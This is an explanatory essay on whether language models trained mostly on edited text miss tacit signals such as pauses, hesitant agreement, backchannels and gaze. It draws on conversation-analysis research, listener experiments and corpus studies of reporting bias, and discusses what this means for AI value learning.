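# What language models miss about human values when written text leaves out tacit social behaviour

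## The claim and the ideas behind it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce language by predicting text. They learn mostly from writing, such as books, news articles, web pages and forum posts. But people often consent, hesitate, approve and object through pauses, tone of voice and glances, or by staying silent where someone might have expected a remark. *Tacit social behaviour* is conduct of this kind, which carries social meaning that nobody puts into words. It is disputed whether a model trained mostly on writing ends up with a distorted picture of this behaviour. The question matters for AI safety because some proposals for safe AI have systems learn what people want from what people have said and written.

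### One reply in four records

Suppose someone asks a friend, "Can you help me move on Saturday?" The friend says nothing for about a second and then answers, "...yeah, sure." Many people would suspect that the friend would rather not, despite the yes, and some would quickly add that it's fine if Saturday is bad. Linguists would call a refusal here a dispreferred response, a reply that goes against the one the request sets up, and the pause makes this yes sound a little like one. The pause isn't conclusive, because the friend may have been checking a calendar.

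An audio recording preserves the length of the silence, the pitch and loudness of the "yeah", and any breath before it, but not the friend's face. According to Loughborough University's *CA tutorial*, an introduction to conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), a tape always holds more information than a transcript.

A detailed transcript keeps less, though still a lot. Conversation analysts use Gail Jefferson's notation, and Clift, Kendrick and colleagues (2024) set out its rules in *Jeffersonian Transcription Conventions*. The friend's reply might appear as "(1.0)" on a line of its own, followed by "ye:ah, sure." The number gives the silence in seconds, and the colon shows that the speaker stretched the preceding sound by about a tenth of a second. The punctuation marks intonation, with the comma suggesting more to come and the full stop showing a fall. Transcribers have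 traditionally timed silences by counting "Mississippi one, Mississippi two" at the speakers' own pace, because the same silence means something different between fast talkers and slow ones.

Clift and colleagues include a real exchange that resembles the moving-day one. A woman named Emma tells another speaker that she will come down after her soup and salad. The other speaker is silent for 1.025 seconds, says "We:ll", pauses for another 0.7 seconds, and says "Oka:y". Emma immediately starts to ask whether the thing has to be done now. Without the timing and stretched vowels, the answer reads "Well, okay", and Emma's question is harder to explain.

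A cleaned transcript of the moving-day reply would read "Yeah, sure", or just "Yes". The Loughborough University tutorial has a words-only transcript of a clip of a mother and daughter. The daughter asks where the cigarettes are, her mother replies that they are in the kitchen, and the daughter remarks that the camera is on. In this version the talk looks brisk. The university's timed transcript of the same clip shows six seconds of silence before the remark about the camera.

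Professional editors clean up speech as a matter of policy. Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament, is "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed, according to UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)*. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) quotes a fuller version of the rule from the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, which adds that the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". The rule is sensible for debates, which people read for the argument. But it depends on editors being able to tell which parts of someone's speech carry meaning, and in the friend's answer, much of the meaning is in the part an editor would normally drop. *Edited text* is writing that someone has composed or cleaned up in this way, so it lacks hesitations, overlaps, timing and tone.

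A novelist can describe the hesitation: "'Yeah,' he said, after a pause that went on slightly too long, 'sure.'" Literary scholars call this a suspended quotation, in which the narrator interrupts a character's speech for at least five words, often to describe a gesture or a silence. Mahlberg and Smith (2012), in *Dickens, the suspended quotation and the corpus*, study it in Dickens, whose narrators also describe silences between speakers: "A pause ensued, in which the schoolmaster looked very awkward." Such a sentence doesn't give the length of the silence in seconds, but it states explicitly that the moment was awkward, which an audio recording does not.

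### How a language model learns from text

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model predicts each next word (or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Developers don't specify what a pause, or anything else, means. The model learns whatever regularities help with prediction, so if sentences about long pauses tend to precede sentences about reluctance, it can learn that pattern.

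*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes an early version in which people wrote example answers for typical situations and others ranked alternative answers from best to worst. Developers used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and trained the language model to score higher. Collins, a sociologist, regards this as socialisation after the fact. A child learns its spoken language and first moral concepts face to face at home, years before it can read, while a language model starts from written material and is taught how to behave later, by people a company has hired.

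What a model learns in pretraining depends on the kind of language it reads. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that every language model is a model of some *variety* of language, meaning a population of texts that share a social background, a setting or a period. Phone calls between friends are one variety and newspaper editorials another. On this view, many faults in language models come from a mismatch between the variety users expect and the one the training text represents. Grieve and colleagues add that ChatGPT's dialogue is narrower and more artificial than everyday English conversation.

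### The claim as a chain

The worry about tacit social behaviour consists of three claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. Written records omit tacit signals or clean them up.
2. Models that learn from those records therefore misjudge the signals.
3. Systems that learn human values from such models, or from the records themselves, therefore aim at the wrong target.

Chrupała (2023), in *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing*, points out that writing loses most of what a voice conveys about the speaker's emotional state and attitude, along with tempo, loudness, intonation and rhythm. It also lacks gestures, facial expressions and posture, and writers usually edit out the fillers, false starts and repairs of spontaneous speech. Chrupała adds that even researchers who study dialogue mostly work from transcripts. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific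 Discourse*, make the stronger claim that some talk is never written down in any form. They argue that physicists learn which papers to ignore largely through conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

Misjudgment is a separate matter, and it involves two abilities that researchers tend to test separately. *Pragmatics* is the study of what people mean by an utterance in context, beyond its literal content. "Can you help me move?" is literally a question about ability, but the speaker is asking for help, and someone who answers only the literal question has failed at pragmatics. *Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel or intend. To read the friend's answer well, a listener has to infer some reluctance and perhaps a wish to hide it.

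A model could mistakenly take the "yeah, sure" at face value, because the written conversations it was trained on contain thousands of similar replies with no pause. Or it could read too much into the pause. Writers seldom mention ordinary silences, an example of what researchers call reporting bias, the tendency to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious. A model that had encountered pauses mainly in tense scenes might therefore interpret every pause as a sign of trouble.

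The last claim concerns *value learning*, which means inferring what people care about from their words, choices or reactions so that a system can act on it. The usual argument for it is that programmers cannot list in advance everything an AI system should avoid, so the system has to learn it. Imagine an assistant that arranges favours within a group of friends and learns from cleaned transcripts of their conversations. One friend always agrees to help, as far as the transcripts show, so the assistant signs that friend up whenever someone in the group moves house.

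The assistant may not have made a mistake. People often do favours they don't feel like doing, and they mean the yes. The friend might be annoyed if someone treated a second's hesitation as a refusal. The argument holds only if the pause reveals something the system ought to count, and how much weight a passing reluctance deserves against a considered agreement is itself partly a question about values.

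One of the three claims can also hold when another fails. A model may judge pauses well even if transcripts omit them, because it has read people's descriptions of them. A model may also misjudge pauses for reasons that have little to do with missing records. If post-training rewarded agreeable answers, for instance, the model might learn to accept every yes without question. A system that misreads the conversation could still get the friend's wishes right by asking, or from other evidence, such as whether the friend turns up on Saturday. And a system that learns directly from transcripts that lack the pause can go wrong even when the best language models read pauses perfectly.

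### The case that text is enough

The rival view starts from the fact that people often write about silence and awkwardness. Novelists have done so for nearly three centuries. Gemmill (2017), in *Novel Conversations, 1740-1817*, traces how Samuel Richardson, James Boswell, Frances Burney and Jane Austen developed ways to render tone, emphasis, pacing, pauses, gesture and movement in prose. They borrowed from stage directions and diaries, and they also used typography. A dash in Richardson, for example, can mark the silence between one speaker and the next. By 1837, when Dickens's *Pickwick Papers* came out as a book, these conventions were so settled that a writer could adopt them without thinking about how they worked.

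Advice columns and internet forums go further than novels, because their purpose is to explain. Someone writes in to report that a friend went quiet before agreeing to help, and asks what it meant. Strangers then argue at length over whether the friend is tired of being asked, has a bad back, or is simply like that. Face-to-face talk rarely comes with such commentary. A person who only heard recordings would have to work out from later events what each silence had meant, whereas a reader gets the signal and several interpretations on the same page. If learning what a pause means is a matter of connecting pauses with states of mind, text may be a better source than recordings.

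Riedl and Harrison (2016) built a value-learning proposal on this idea. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, they hypothesise that an AI able to read and understand stories can learn a culture's tacit values. Riedl told Vice (*AI can learn values from reading*) that "we don't have a user manual for human culture", but that we do have the collected works of people who put their values on display. The standard example is a robot that goes out to buy milk. Stealing the milk would be quickest, but the robot learns from stories that people queue, behave politely and pay. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, turns this lesson into rewards and punishments (The Christian Science Monitor, *Worried about amoral robots Try reading them a story*).

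Even Collins's research programme offers an argument for this side. It holds that in some senses "language contains practice", meaning that someone immersed deeply enough in a group's language can pass as a member under questioning without having done what members do. Collins and Thorne tie this immersion to spoken discourse, but they also describe how spoken knowledge gets written down. Early builders of one type of gas laser who followed the circuit diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Builders who had learned from a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down above the electrode, which kept a connecting lead short and gave the laser a chance of working. The explanation, which involves the lead's inductance, became common written knowledge only later.

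That history weakens their argument when it is applied to hesitant friends. Laser builders had a secret because their craft was new, but reluctant agreement is very old, and writers have had ample time to describe it. The argument holds up better for local habits that nobody has written down, such as how people in one office decline a meeting, or how this particular friend sounds when the answer is really no.

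Riedl has also acknowledged limits, including two recorded in a National Academies account: the next event in a story is not always the next event in time, and different cultures will need different agents, which raises the question of who chooses what an agent reads. A novelist's choice of which pauses to mention is a similar limit. So there are good grounds for the rival view that text contains a great deal about tacit signals, but weaker grounds for its claim that these signals appear in the same proportions in text as in life.

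### Knowing, noticing and acting

Both sides can talk past each other, because "the model doesn't understand the pause" can mean several things.

A model might lack *knowledge* of the signal. One can test this by asking it directly what it suggests when a friend hesitates for a second and then agrees to help. A good answer would mention both reluctance and the innocent explanations. Some philosophers would require more than good answers before saying the model has knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which depends on the causal structure inside the system. Roughly, one shared internal state must help produce all the answers that a rule covers, so separately memorised answers would not qualify.

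Knowledge of hesitation in this sense does not guarantee noticing it. In a live exchange, the model has to pick out the hesitation in "...yeah, sure" unprompted, perhaps while drawing up a packing list. It cannot do so if a voice assistant converts speech to plain words first and drops the pause. The model then receives only "yeah, sure", even if it could write a good essay on hesitation. A person given the same input would miss the hesitation too.

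A model also needs the *disposition to act* on what it notices. A considerate human who noticed the friend's hesitation might offer a way out, ask whether another day would suit better, or let it pass and bring good coffee on Saturday. A model could detect the reluctance, describe it accurately if asked, and still confirm the booking, because its post-training favoured completing the task or taking people at their word. More novels in the training text or better audio input would probably do little for such a model, and its developers would have to change what they reward.

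## Recordings of conversation: how people hesitate, refuse and approve

Since the 1970s, conversation analysts have studied how people accept and refuse things, often using recorded phone calls, where speakers have only their voices. None of these studies tests a language model, but they catalogue the signals in a full record of talk, which might be missing from the edited text used to train a model.

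### Why acceptances are short and refusals are long

The textbook example comes from a call in which Rose invites Bea over twice. When Rose says "Why don't you come and see me sometimes", Bea answers "I would like to", starting before Rose has finished the last word. When Rose offers a cup of coffee that same morning, Bea takes a breath and begins "Well that's awfully sweet of you". She says she doesn't think she can make it, because she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, point out that Bea thanks Rose, hedges and gives an excuse only when she refuses.

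Analysts use the term "preference organisation" for the difference between how people accept and refuse invitations, offers and requests. Accepting lets the plan go ahead and does the relationship no harm, so people can do it immediately and without comment. Refusing stops the plan and can look like a rejection of the person, so people tend to warn that bad news is coming ("well"), show appreciation, and blame circumstances. This also delays the refusal and gives the person who asked a chance to change the question before anyone has said no.

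Acceptance is the *preferred* response in this sense even if nobody wants it. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) gives the example of someone who feels obliged to offer the last of their chocolates but hopes the other person won't take it.

In another much-quoted exchange, one speaker asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" and hears nothing for 1.7 seconds. The speaker then asks, "Nothing special?", and the other person replies, "No. Every- everybody takes their turns." The first question favoured a yes. Rewording it to favour a no lets the other person deliver the disappointing news as a form of agreement. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) quotes a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds, and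 then supplies the negative answer, "Probably not."

In a words-only transcript, the exchange about the cook would be two questions in a row and an answer. A reader could guess that something had happened between the questions, since people don't usually lower their expectations so abruptly without a reason, but might also take the first speaker for a pessimist. Silences often leave traces like this in what people say next, and a model can learn from these traces, although they are weaker evidence than the silence itself.

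### How late is late?

In conversation, the gap between one person's turn and the next averages roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds, which makes a full second a long pause. Preparing even a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds, so people must start planning their replies while the other person is still talking.

In the best-known comparison across languages, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. Average gaps ran from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish, with English at 236. Confirming answers came faster on average than disconfirming ones, and the difference was significant in seven of the ten languages. In all ten languages, answers came faster than replies that didn't answer the question. The averages depend on the sample and the method. Levinson and Torreira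 list figures for English from 236 to 480 milliseconds, and *Human turn-taking development*, a review of research on young children, cites a later study of 24 languages with an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

Averages can also hide the pattern that matters. Kendrick and Torreira searched 185 phone calls in English and analysed 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, proposals and suggestions. People accepted in 63% of cases and gave a dispreferred response in the other 37%. When the researchers checked the standard claim that refusals come late, the answer depended on where they stopped the clock:

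- At the first audible sound, the most common refusals came about 50 milliseconds *earlier* than the most common acceptances, because people who refuse often take a breath first, and the breath can overlap the end of the question.
- At the first word, including "um" or "well", the most common gap was about 250 milliseconds for both.
- At the first word after any "um" or "well", refusals lagged clearly, with a peak at about 600 milliseconds against 300 for acceptances.

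Most refusals start on time, so a prompt start is weak evidence of willingness. A long delay is more informative. Bögels and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the replies that came after 700 milliseconds or more were dispreferred. This is based on few cases, since Kendrick and Torreira's percentages work out at roughly 18 refusals and 11 acceptances.

Most of those late acceptances were not straightforward. Kendrick and Torreira sorted the replies by both form and content, and found that timing was more closely related to form.

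| Reply | Number (share of 195) | Most common start of first word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 (45%) | 275 ms after the question | "What a good idea" |
| Qualified acceptance | 36 (18%) | 500 ms after | "Yes as far as I know" |
| Ordinary refusal | 54 (28%) | 325 ms after | "Uhm … no I don't think so" |
| Flat refusal | 18 (9%) | 50 ms before the question ends | "Oh no" |

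By these figures, about nine of the 11 late acceptances were qualified and two were plain. The friend's "...yeah, sure" in the moving-day example, plainly worded but a second late, would be rare in this corpus, which may be partly why it sounds wrong. If the friend's voice had been low or flat, the researchers would have counted the reply as qualified.

Only a quarter of dispreferred replies were flat refusals, and critics of the "no means no" campaign against sexual assault have stressed the same general reluctance to say no. But a fast, blunt refusal isn't necessarily unfriendly. When Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit in return for a favour, Joy says "Oh Les for goodness sake" just before Leslie finishes, and tells her she doesn't want anything. If Joy had hesitated or accepted, it might have seemed that she did the favour for a reward.

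### What listeners make of a pause

Recordings alone don't prove that listeners treat a pause as a sign of reluctance. Roberts, Francis and Morgan tested this in a 2006 experiment, described by Kendrick and Torreira. They played people staged phone calls in which one speaker asked for something, such as a lift, and the other said "Sure!" after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. Listeners rated the second speaker as less willing as the silence grew, although the speaker always said yes. Roberts, Margutti and Takano found the same decline among speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese in *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence* (2011).

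Roberts and Francis later varied the gap before a reply in steps of 100 milliseconds. Ratings did not differ significantly between 200 and 700 milliseconds, then dropped between 700 and 800. This is about where refusals start to outnumber acceptances in Kendrick and Torreira's phone calls. The agreement between the experiment and the recorded calls is fairly good evidence that listeners have learned the pattern in real conversation, at least in American English.

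In these experiments, listeners gave their ratings after hearing the yes. Bögels and colleagues tested whether the silence changes what people expect before the answer arrives. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 34 Dutch speakers and analysed data from 32. The stimuli were 120 real requests, offers, proposals and invitations from recorded Dutch phone calls. After each one, the researchers spliced in 300 or 1,000 milliseconds of background noise from the same call, then a neutral-sounding *ja* ("yes") or *nee* ("no") from elsewhere in the recordings. Each participant heard all 120 items, 30 in each of the four combinations of silence length and answer.

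The researchers looked mainly at the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and tends to be larger when the word fits its context badly. After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes", which suggests that listeners had expected a "yes". After the long gap, this difference disappeared. The researchers found no sign that a delayed "yes" had become the surprising answer, which they had thought possible. A second of silence seems to have made "no" unsurprising without making listeners expect it. The researchers suggest that long gaps may be too rare to create a strong expectation, or that a general bias towards cooperative replies may offset the effect of the delay.

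The evidence that gap length mattered is reasonable but not overwhelming. The effect was statistically significant in the preselected window from 300 to 500 milliseconds (p = 0.032), but only marginal over the whole second after the answer began (p = 0.1). A separate, later brain response was stronger for "no" than for "yes" after both gaps. Bögels and colleagues attribute this difference to the social awkwardness of refusal, particularly when it comes without the usual "well" or excuse. They could not rule out that it arose because *ja* is at least five times as common as *nee* in the Dutch recordings. The participants were also overhearing strangers, and the effects might be stronger in people waiting for an answer to their own question.

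In a questionnaire afterwards, only one participant reported noticing anything about the timing. If people can respond to a pause without noticing it, they are unlikely to mention it when they later write about the conversation. That would add to the reporting bias in written accounts of silence.

### Faces before the answer

In face-to-face conversation, someone who asks a question can often see cues to the answer before the other person speaks. Emmendorfer and Holler (2025), in *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses*, showed animated conversations to 77 Dutch speakers online. Each clip ended with a question and one second of the listener's face, frozen in one of eight expressions. Participants then rated the answer they expected, from 1 ("definitely yes") to 6 ("definitely no").

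A straight gaze, the baseline, had an average rating of 3.08, with higher ratings meaning that participants leaned towards expecting a no. For the same questions, smiles averaged 1.20 and nose wrinkles 5.29. Looking away (3.91) and frowning (4.34) also shifted expectations towards no. The squint was nearly useless as a cue, with 51% of ratings on the yes side. The researchers had predicted that a dimpler, a tightening at the corner of the mouth, would suggest a no, because it can be part of the face people make when they disagree. Participants took it as a yes, perhaps because it resembles a one-sided smile when it appears alone. The experiment measured only what people expected, and it showed them one animated expression at a time, whereas real faces combine several.

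Evidence about gaze also comes from real conversation. Pekarek Doehler, Polak-Yitzhaki and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response*, cite eye-tracking research in which English speakers looked away during 82% of dispreferred answers to yes-or-no questions and looked at the questioner during 61% of preferred ones. Their own study covers Czech, French, Hebrew, Mandarin and Romanian, though only two cases are Romanian. They collected dispreferred replies that began with a phrase like "I dunno", and the speaker was looking away in about 90% of them.

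Speakers can use "I dunno" to avoid answering a question as asked, rather than to claim ignorance. In one Hebrew conversation, Alex says that his session with some students wasn't much fun, and his friend asks why. Alex looks away and says, roughly, "I dunno, it's no fun." Speakers also tend to slur the phrase when they use it this way, so that French *je ne sais pas* becomes something like *chais pas*. If an editor restores the full spelling and has no way to record the gaze, the written sentence looks like a sincere claim of ignorance.

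### Approval, and the work of "mm hm"

People can signal approval with speed alone. "What a good idea" in the table above came 98 milliseconds after the proposal. But much of what sounds like approval in conversation is a *backchannel*, a short signal such as "mm hm" or a nod that a listener gives while the other person remains the speaker. In an example from Levinson and Torreira, a speaker says that Vera was on the phone to her mother, and the listener says "mm hm". The speaker adds that Vera got off the phone and was incredibly upset, and the listener says "Mm hm" again. The listener is passing up a chance to speak so that the story can go on, not approving of Vera's distress or even agreeing that she was upset.

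"Yeah" is harder to interpret because it has several uses. After a request, it can commit the speaker to doing something. After an opinion, it can express agreement, and in the middle of a story it may just mean "go on". A listener has to work out which is meant from what came before, how the word sounded and whether the other speaker carried on talking.

These small signals also account for much of the simultaneous talk in conversation. In about 38 hours of American phone calls, Levinson and Torreira found both people speaking at once only 3.8% of the time. In a random sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief agreement such as "yeah" or "right". To keep the text readable, a transcriber can delete the backchannels, which removes evidence that the other person was listening, or give each one its own line, which makes it look like a reply. A system that learns values from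 transcripts with these separate lines could then count every "mm hm" as approval.

### What different transcripts keep

Besides timed silences and stretched vowels, Jefferson's notation can record most of the other signals above. Square brackets show where two people overlap, ".hhh" is an audible in-breath, and degree signs surround quiet speech. In one call, Anne proposes meeting on Monday, and after half a second Nina answers "°Okay°". Anne goes on with the arrangements, but it soon turns out that Nina has a lunch that day. A words-only transcript shows just "Okay" at that point, which gives the reader no hint of the conflict.

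Even detailed transcripts can understate how long silences last. Kendrick and Torreira compared Jefferson's own timings, made by ear, with computer measurements of the same recordings. Her timings ranked the silences in nearly the same order but were consistently shorter. On their fitted line, a silence of 700 milliseconds would typically appear in the transcript as a little under half a second. Anyone who trained a model on such transcripts and then applied it to machine-timed audio would have to correct for the difference.

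Ordinary transcripts keep some cues to reluctance better than others, and some of the best cues are words. In the phone calls, a reply that began with "well" had a 0.78 probability of being dispreferred. The probability was 0.67 for "um" or "uhm", 0.60 for an in-breath, and 0.21 for replies with none of these. A careful words-only transcript keeps "well", a tidier one drops "um", and nearly all drop the breath. Kendrick and Torreira had four ways of recognising a qualified acceptance, and three would mostly survive in plain words: an explicit condition, a phrase such as "maybe" or "I think", and a follow-up in which the other person treats the yes as not good enough. Only the fourth, a reluctant tone of voice, needs the recording. So a model that reads unpolished transcripts should be able to identify many reluctant answers. It would have most trouble with replies like the friend's, where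 the wording is plain and only the delivery shows reluctance.

### When a pause means something else

A delay can have many causes besides reluctance. *Expanded transition spaces* (Gardner and Mushin, 2015) lists several from earlier research, including a search for a word, trouble hearing, and puzzlement about what the other person is offering. Listeners make some allowance for this, and don't hold a long pause against someone speaking a foreign language. People answer factual questions more slowly when they are less confident, and they tend to pause longer before a lie than before the truth. But when a council member asked Rob Ford, then mayor of Toronto, whether he had bought illegal drugs in the last two years, Ford was silent for eight seconds and then gave the true and damaging answer "Yes I have."

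Communities also differ in how much silence they treat as normal. Gardner and Mushin recorded conversations among elderly Garrwa-speaking Aboriginal women in northern Australia. The women took turns by the same basic rules as English speakers, but silences of up to a second and a half were common after a direct question. In one case, while the women were reminiscing about gathering waterlilies to eat, one held the questioner's gaze for 1.4 seconds and then gave a full and willing answer. When nobody in particular had to speak next, several seconds could pass without any sign of a problem.

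One of Gardner and Mushin's examples is less convincing than others. When one woman urges the other two to hurry up so they can leave, the two agree after 1.2 and 2.4 seconds. Gardner and Mushin treat this as ordinary slow-paced talk, but neither of the two gets ready to go, so a sceptic could argue that the delays signalled reluctance.

The Garrwa findings seem somewhat inconsistent with those of Stivers and colleagues, who found that the average gap in every language they tested was within a quarter of a second of the overall mean, and concluded that earlier reports had exaggerated cultural differences. Gardner and Mushin think the setting may matter more than the culture. They found similar silences among Anglo-Australian couples at home in the evening, including one of 4.3 seconds after a question, though the man may have been reading the newspaper. People who know each other well and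 have nothing urgent to discuss may feel less pressure to fill silences.

A rule that treats a 700-millisecond pause as a warning sign could therefore work fairly well for phone calls in English but badly for two people talking on a porch. Knowing how quickly the friend usually answers would help in interpreting their one-second pause, and someone who has known them for years has learned this without trying.

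## Corpus studies: what written text leaves out

People write down only a small and unrepresentative part of what happens between them. Researchers who built programs to collect facts from text ran into this problem long before ChatGPT. Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that time. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, retell this story as an example of reporting bias, which can make how often something appears in text very different from how often it happens in life.

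"Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition" reports how often phrases appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". A program that learned facts from a separate collection of books, news and blogs found almost a million statements implying that people have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 implying that they have a spleen.

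### Why people leave out the obvious

Part of the explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Suppose two people both assume that pencils are yellow. Saying "yellow pencil" would add nothing, so they usually just say "pencil". If the pencil is blue, they mention the colour because the listener would otherwise picture a yellow one. Over millions of sentences, the phrase "blue pencil" therefore appears far more often than the number of blue pencils would suggest. This doesn't mislead listeners, who assume yellow when no colour is mentioned. A program that only counts phrases lacks this background knowledge and could easily infer that most pencils are blue.

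What people report depends on how much they care about it as well as how surprising it is. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people report unsurprising things they care about, such as deaths in a forest fire, and skip unusual but trivial ones, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep. The friend's one-second pause before "yeah, sure" is more like the scratch. Such pauses before a plain yes were rare in Kendrick and Torreira's phone calls, but hardly anyone would write one down unless something came of it. If the friend failed to turn up on Saturday, the writer would have a reason to remember the pause as a warning.

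### How large the distortion can be

A little arithmetic shows how this affects a learner. Suppose an event can turn out in two ways. The number of written reports of each outcome is the number of times it happens multiplied by the chance that someone writes about it. Dividing one by the other gives:

*odds in text = odds in life × ratio of mention rates*

In an invented example, people let 60 of 100 rude acts pass and challenge the other 40. Writers record 10% of the challenges, which make better stories, but only 2% of the acts that people let pass. On average, that produces 4 written challenges and 1.2 written cases of letting the act pass, so 77% of the rude acts in the text are challenged, compared with 40% in life. A reader who trusted the text would think that people usually challenge rudeness, when they usually let it pass.

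The amount of text doesn't affect the figure. Ten times as much writing of the same kind would contain 40 challenges and 12 cases of letting it go, so challenges would still make up 77%. Correcting the figure requires the ratio of mention rates, which has to come from evidence outside the text, such as recordings or diaries.

A factor of five is reasonable. Gordon and Van Durme report that the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet their web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Dividing mentions by crashes gives each plane crash roughly 2,700 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. This estimate is crude because the text also covers other years and countries, and thousands of mentions can concern a single disaster.

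Nobody knows the ratio for rude acts. Surveys have found a harsher picture of norm enforcement in language models than among people, as the invented example would predict. But some kinds of writing could create the opposite bias. People write to advice columns because they said nothing and regret it, so a model trained only on those letters might overestimate how often people let rude acts pass.

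### Unwritten, cleaned up or narrated

Tacit behaviour can go missing from text in three ways, each causing a different kind of error. The first is that often nobody writes it down. When a dinner guest makes a rude remark and the others carry on eating, there is usually no record. The formula describes this kind of loss, in which every existing report may be accurate but the reports together misrepresent how common each behaviour is.

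Editors who clean up a transcript keep the words but remove the cues to how they were meant. The friend's "yeah, sure" then reads as a plain yes, which the friend never gave. For a system that learns what people agree to, this could be worse than having no record.

Interruptions in the flow of speech, such as fillers, repetitions and restarts, make up about 5 to 10% of natural conversation, according to an estimate cited in *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2023). Engineers who build speech recognition systems have mostly tried to detect these interruptions so that they can delete them. In *Umm... With Transformers?*, Porupski, Dropuljić and Ljubešić (2026) ran an automatic detector over almost 4,000 hours of speeches in the Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments and found averages of 1.4 to 3.5 filled pauses ("uh" or "um") a minute. An editor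 following rules like Hansard's would presumably remove these pauses.

It is less clear how much meaning is lost when an editor deletes filled pauses such as "um". When a politician spoke one syllable per second faster than usual, the rate of filled pauses fell by about a third, which suggests that most of them reflect the effort of planning a sentence. Politicians also used slightly more of them when their words were more positive. So "um" is a poor sign of discomfort in a parliamentary speech, and deleting it there probably loses little. Deleting it matters more in the reply to a request, where the other person expects a yes or no.

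Clean-up is also incomplete. *Mind the Pause* (2026), a study of Indian languages, reports that about 30% of sentences in conversational YouTube recordings contain at least one such interruption, and that many remain in automatic transcripts. Its remedy is another program that removes them. Unlike fillers, silence has no spelling, so an ordinary transcript can keep every "um" and still omit the one-second pause before "yeah, sure".

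Novelists and forum posters describe only the silences they have noticed and decided to mention. A model trained on their descriptions gets little practice at distinguishing meaningful pauses from those in which someone was just looking for a word. And when a writer puts only "he agreed", the reader can't tell whether the yes was prompt or reluctant, and will probably assume whichever is more common.

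Text also contains indirect evidence about what people leave unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that take something for granted or report a broken expectation. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "She said yes without hesitating" would be odd to write if nobody ever hesitated, and "for once, someone said something" implies that people usually keep quiet. A capable reader can learn from such sentences that letting things pass is normal, but would find it much harder to learn that it happens 60% of the time.

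### Do models inherit the bias?

Tests of this have mostly used physical facts, because researchers can check those independently. In an early study, *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that language models of the time estimated how common unmentioned everyday events are better than their training text would suggest, but overestimated very rare events even more than the text overstates them.

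For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with books, Wikipedia and language models. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word in front of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, only 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. This fits Grice's maxim, since people name the colour more often when the listener couldn't guess it.

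The models Paik and colleagues tested reproduced the distortion. Overall, their colour estimates were closer to the frequencies in text than to people's judgments. For objects with one typical colour, the best language model was right 42.9% of the time, while choosing the colour that appears most often before the object's name in books was right 43.9% of the time.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models on the same 521 objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, named the most typical colour for 64.9% of the objects, compared with 36.3% for predictions based on word counts from books. It scored 80.8% on objects with one typical colour. The researchers examined ten errors and judged only one to be a clear mistake (red picnic baskets). From the smallest version of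 PaLM to the largest, answers moved closer to human judgments and slightly further from the frequencies in books. This is good evidence that the largest models were doing more than repeating common phrases.

But PaLM reached 64.9% only after seeing five worked examples. Without them it scored 42.6%, not far above the book counts. It had evidently learned a good deal about colours that it didn't show without examples. A model that fails a test on some social signal could likewise have learned more about it than the test shows.

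People tend to omit position, number, negation ("not", "no") and time order ("before", "after") from image captions. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium writes that they are at the game, and doesn't count the people in it or list what is missing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated how often these four kinds of information appear in a collection of two billion captioned web images. About 1.7% of captions involved counting, 0.2% time order, and 0.1% each position and negation, compared with 3.2% that contained the word "black".

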